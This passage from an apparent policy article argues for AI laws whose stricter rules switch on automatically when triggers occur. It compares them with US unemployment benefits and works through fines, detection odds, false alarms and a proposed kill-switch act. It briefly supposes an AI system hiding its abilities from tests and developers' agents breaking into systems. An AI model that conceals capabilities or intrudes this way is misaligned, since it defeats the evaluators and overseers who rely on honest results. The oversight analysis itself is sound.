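A legislature can reduce that risk by passing a law now whose stricter parts take effect only when a specified event occurs. The United States has done this with unemployment benefits since 1970. When unemployment in a state passes a set level, people there can get extra weeks of payments without a new vote in Congress. For AI, the trigger might be a model reaching a Critical level, a serious break-in by a developer's agents, or AI systems leading more than half of a company's research. Developers might then need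 a licence for the next training run, or have to wait 90 days before using a new model for research.

Staged rules suit people who think it is too early for strict rules, because the strict rules would impose little burden if the danger never came. They also remove the need to pass a law in a hurry, when companies would have the most to lose and legislators would have the least time to think.

Unemployment is a good trigger because government statisticians measure it every month. But developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, and a costly trigger would give them a reason to withhold it. Suppose declaring a model Critical would cost a company $2 billion in delayed sales, and the company has a 20% chance of being caught if it hides the result. A fine would have to exceed $10 billion to make honesty cheaper. California's current maximum is $1 million per violation. Evaluators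 inside the company would help more than a higher fine because they would raise the chance of detection.

Several triggers are safer than one. If each of three independent signals has a 60% chance of appearing in time, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. But if each also has a 10% chance of being a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 27%, so the first response should be one that officials can quickly reverse, such as a 30-day halt. The signals also might not be independent. A system that hid its abilities from one test would probably hide them from the others, which is a reason to include a trigger that doesn't depend on the system's behaviour, such as the amount of compute a company uses.

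A trigger could also take effect without anyone's permission. Under the SAFE AI Act, the emergency power belongs to the commerce secretary, who serves the president, and Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". An automatic rule would bind a reluctant administration, at least until someone persuaded a court or Congress to suspend it. The means to carry out the rule would have to exist beforehand. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of suspending them or shutting them down.
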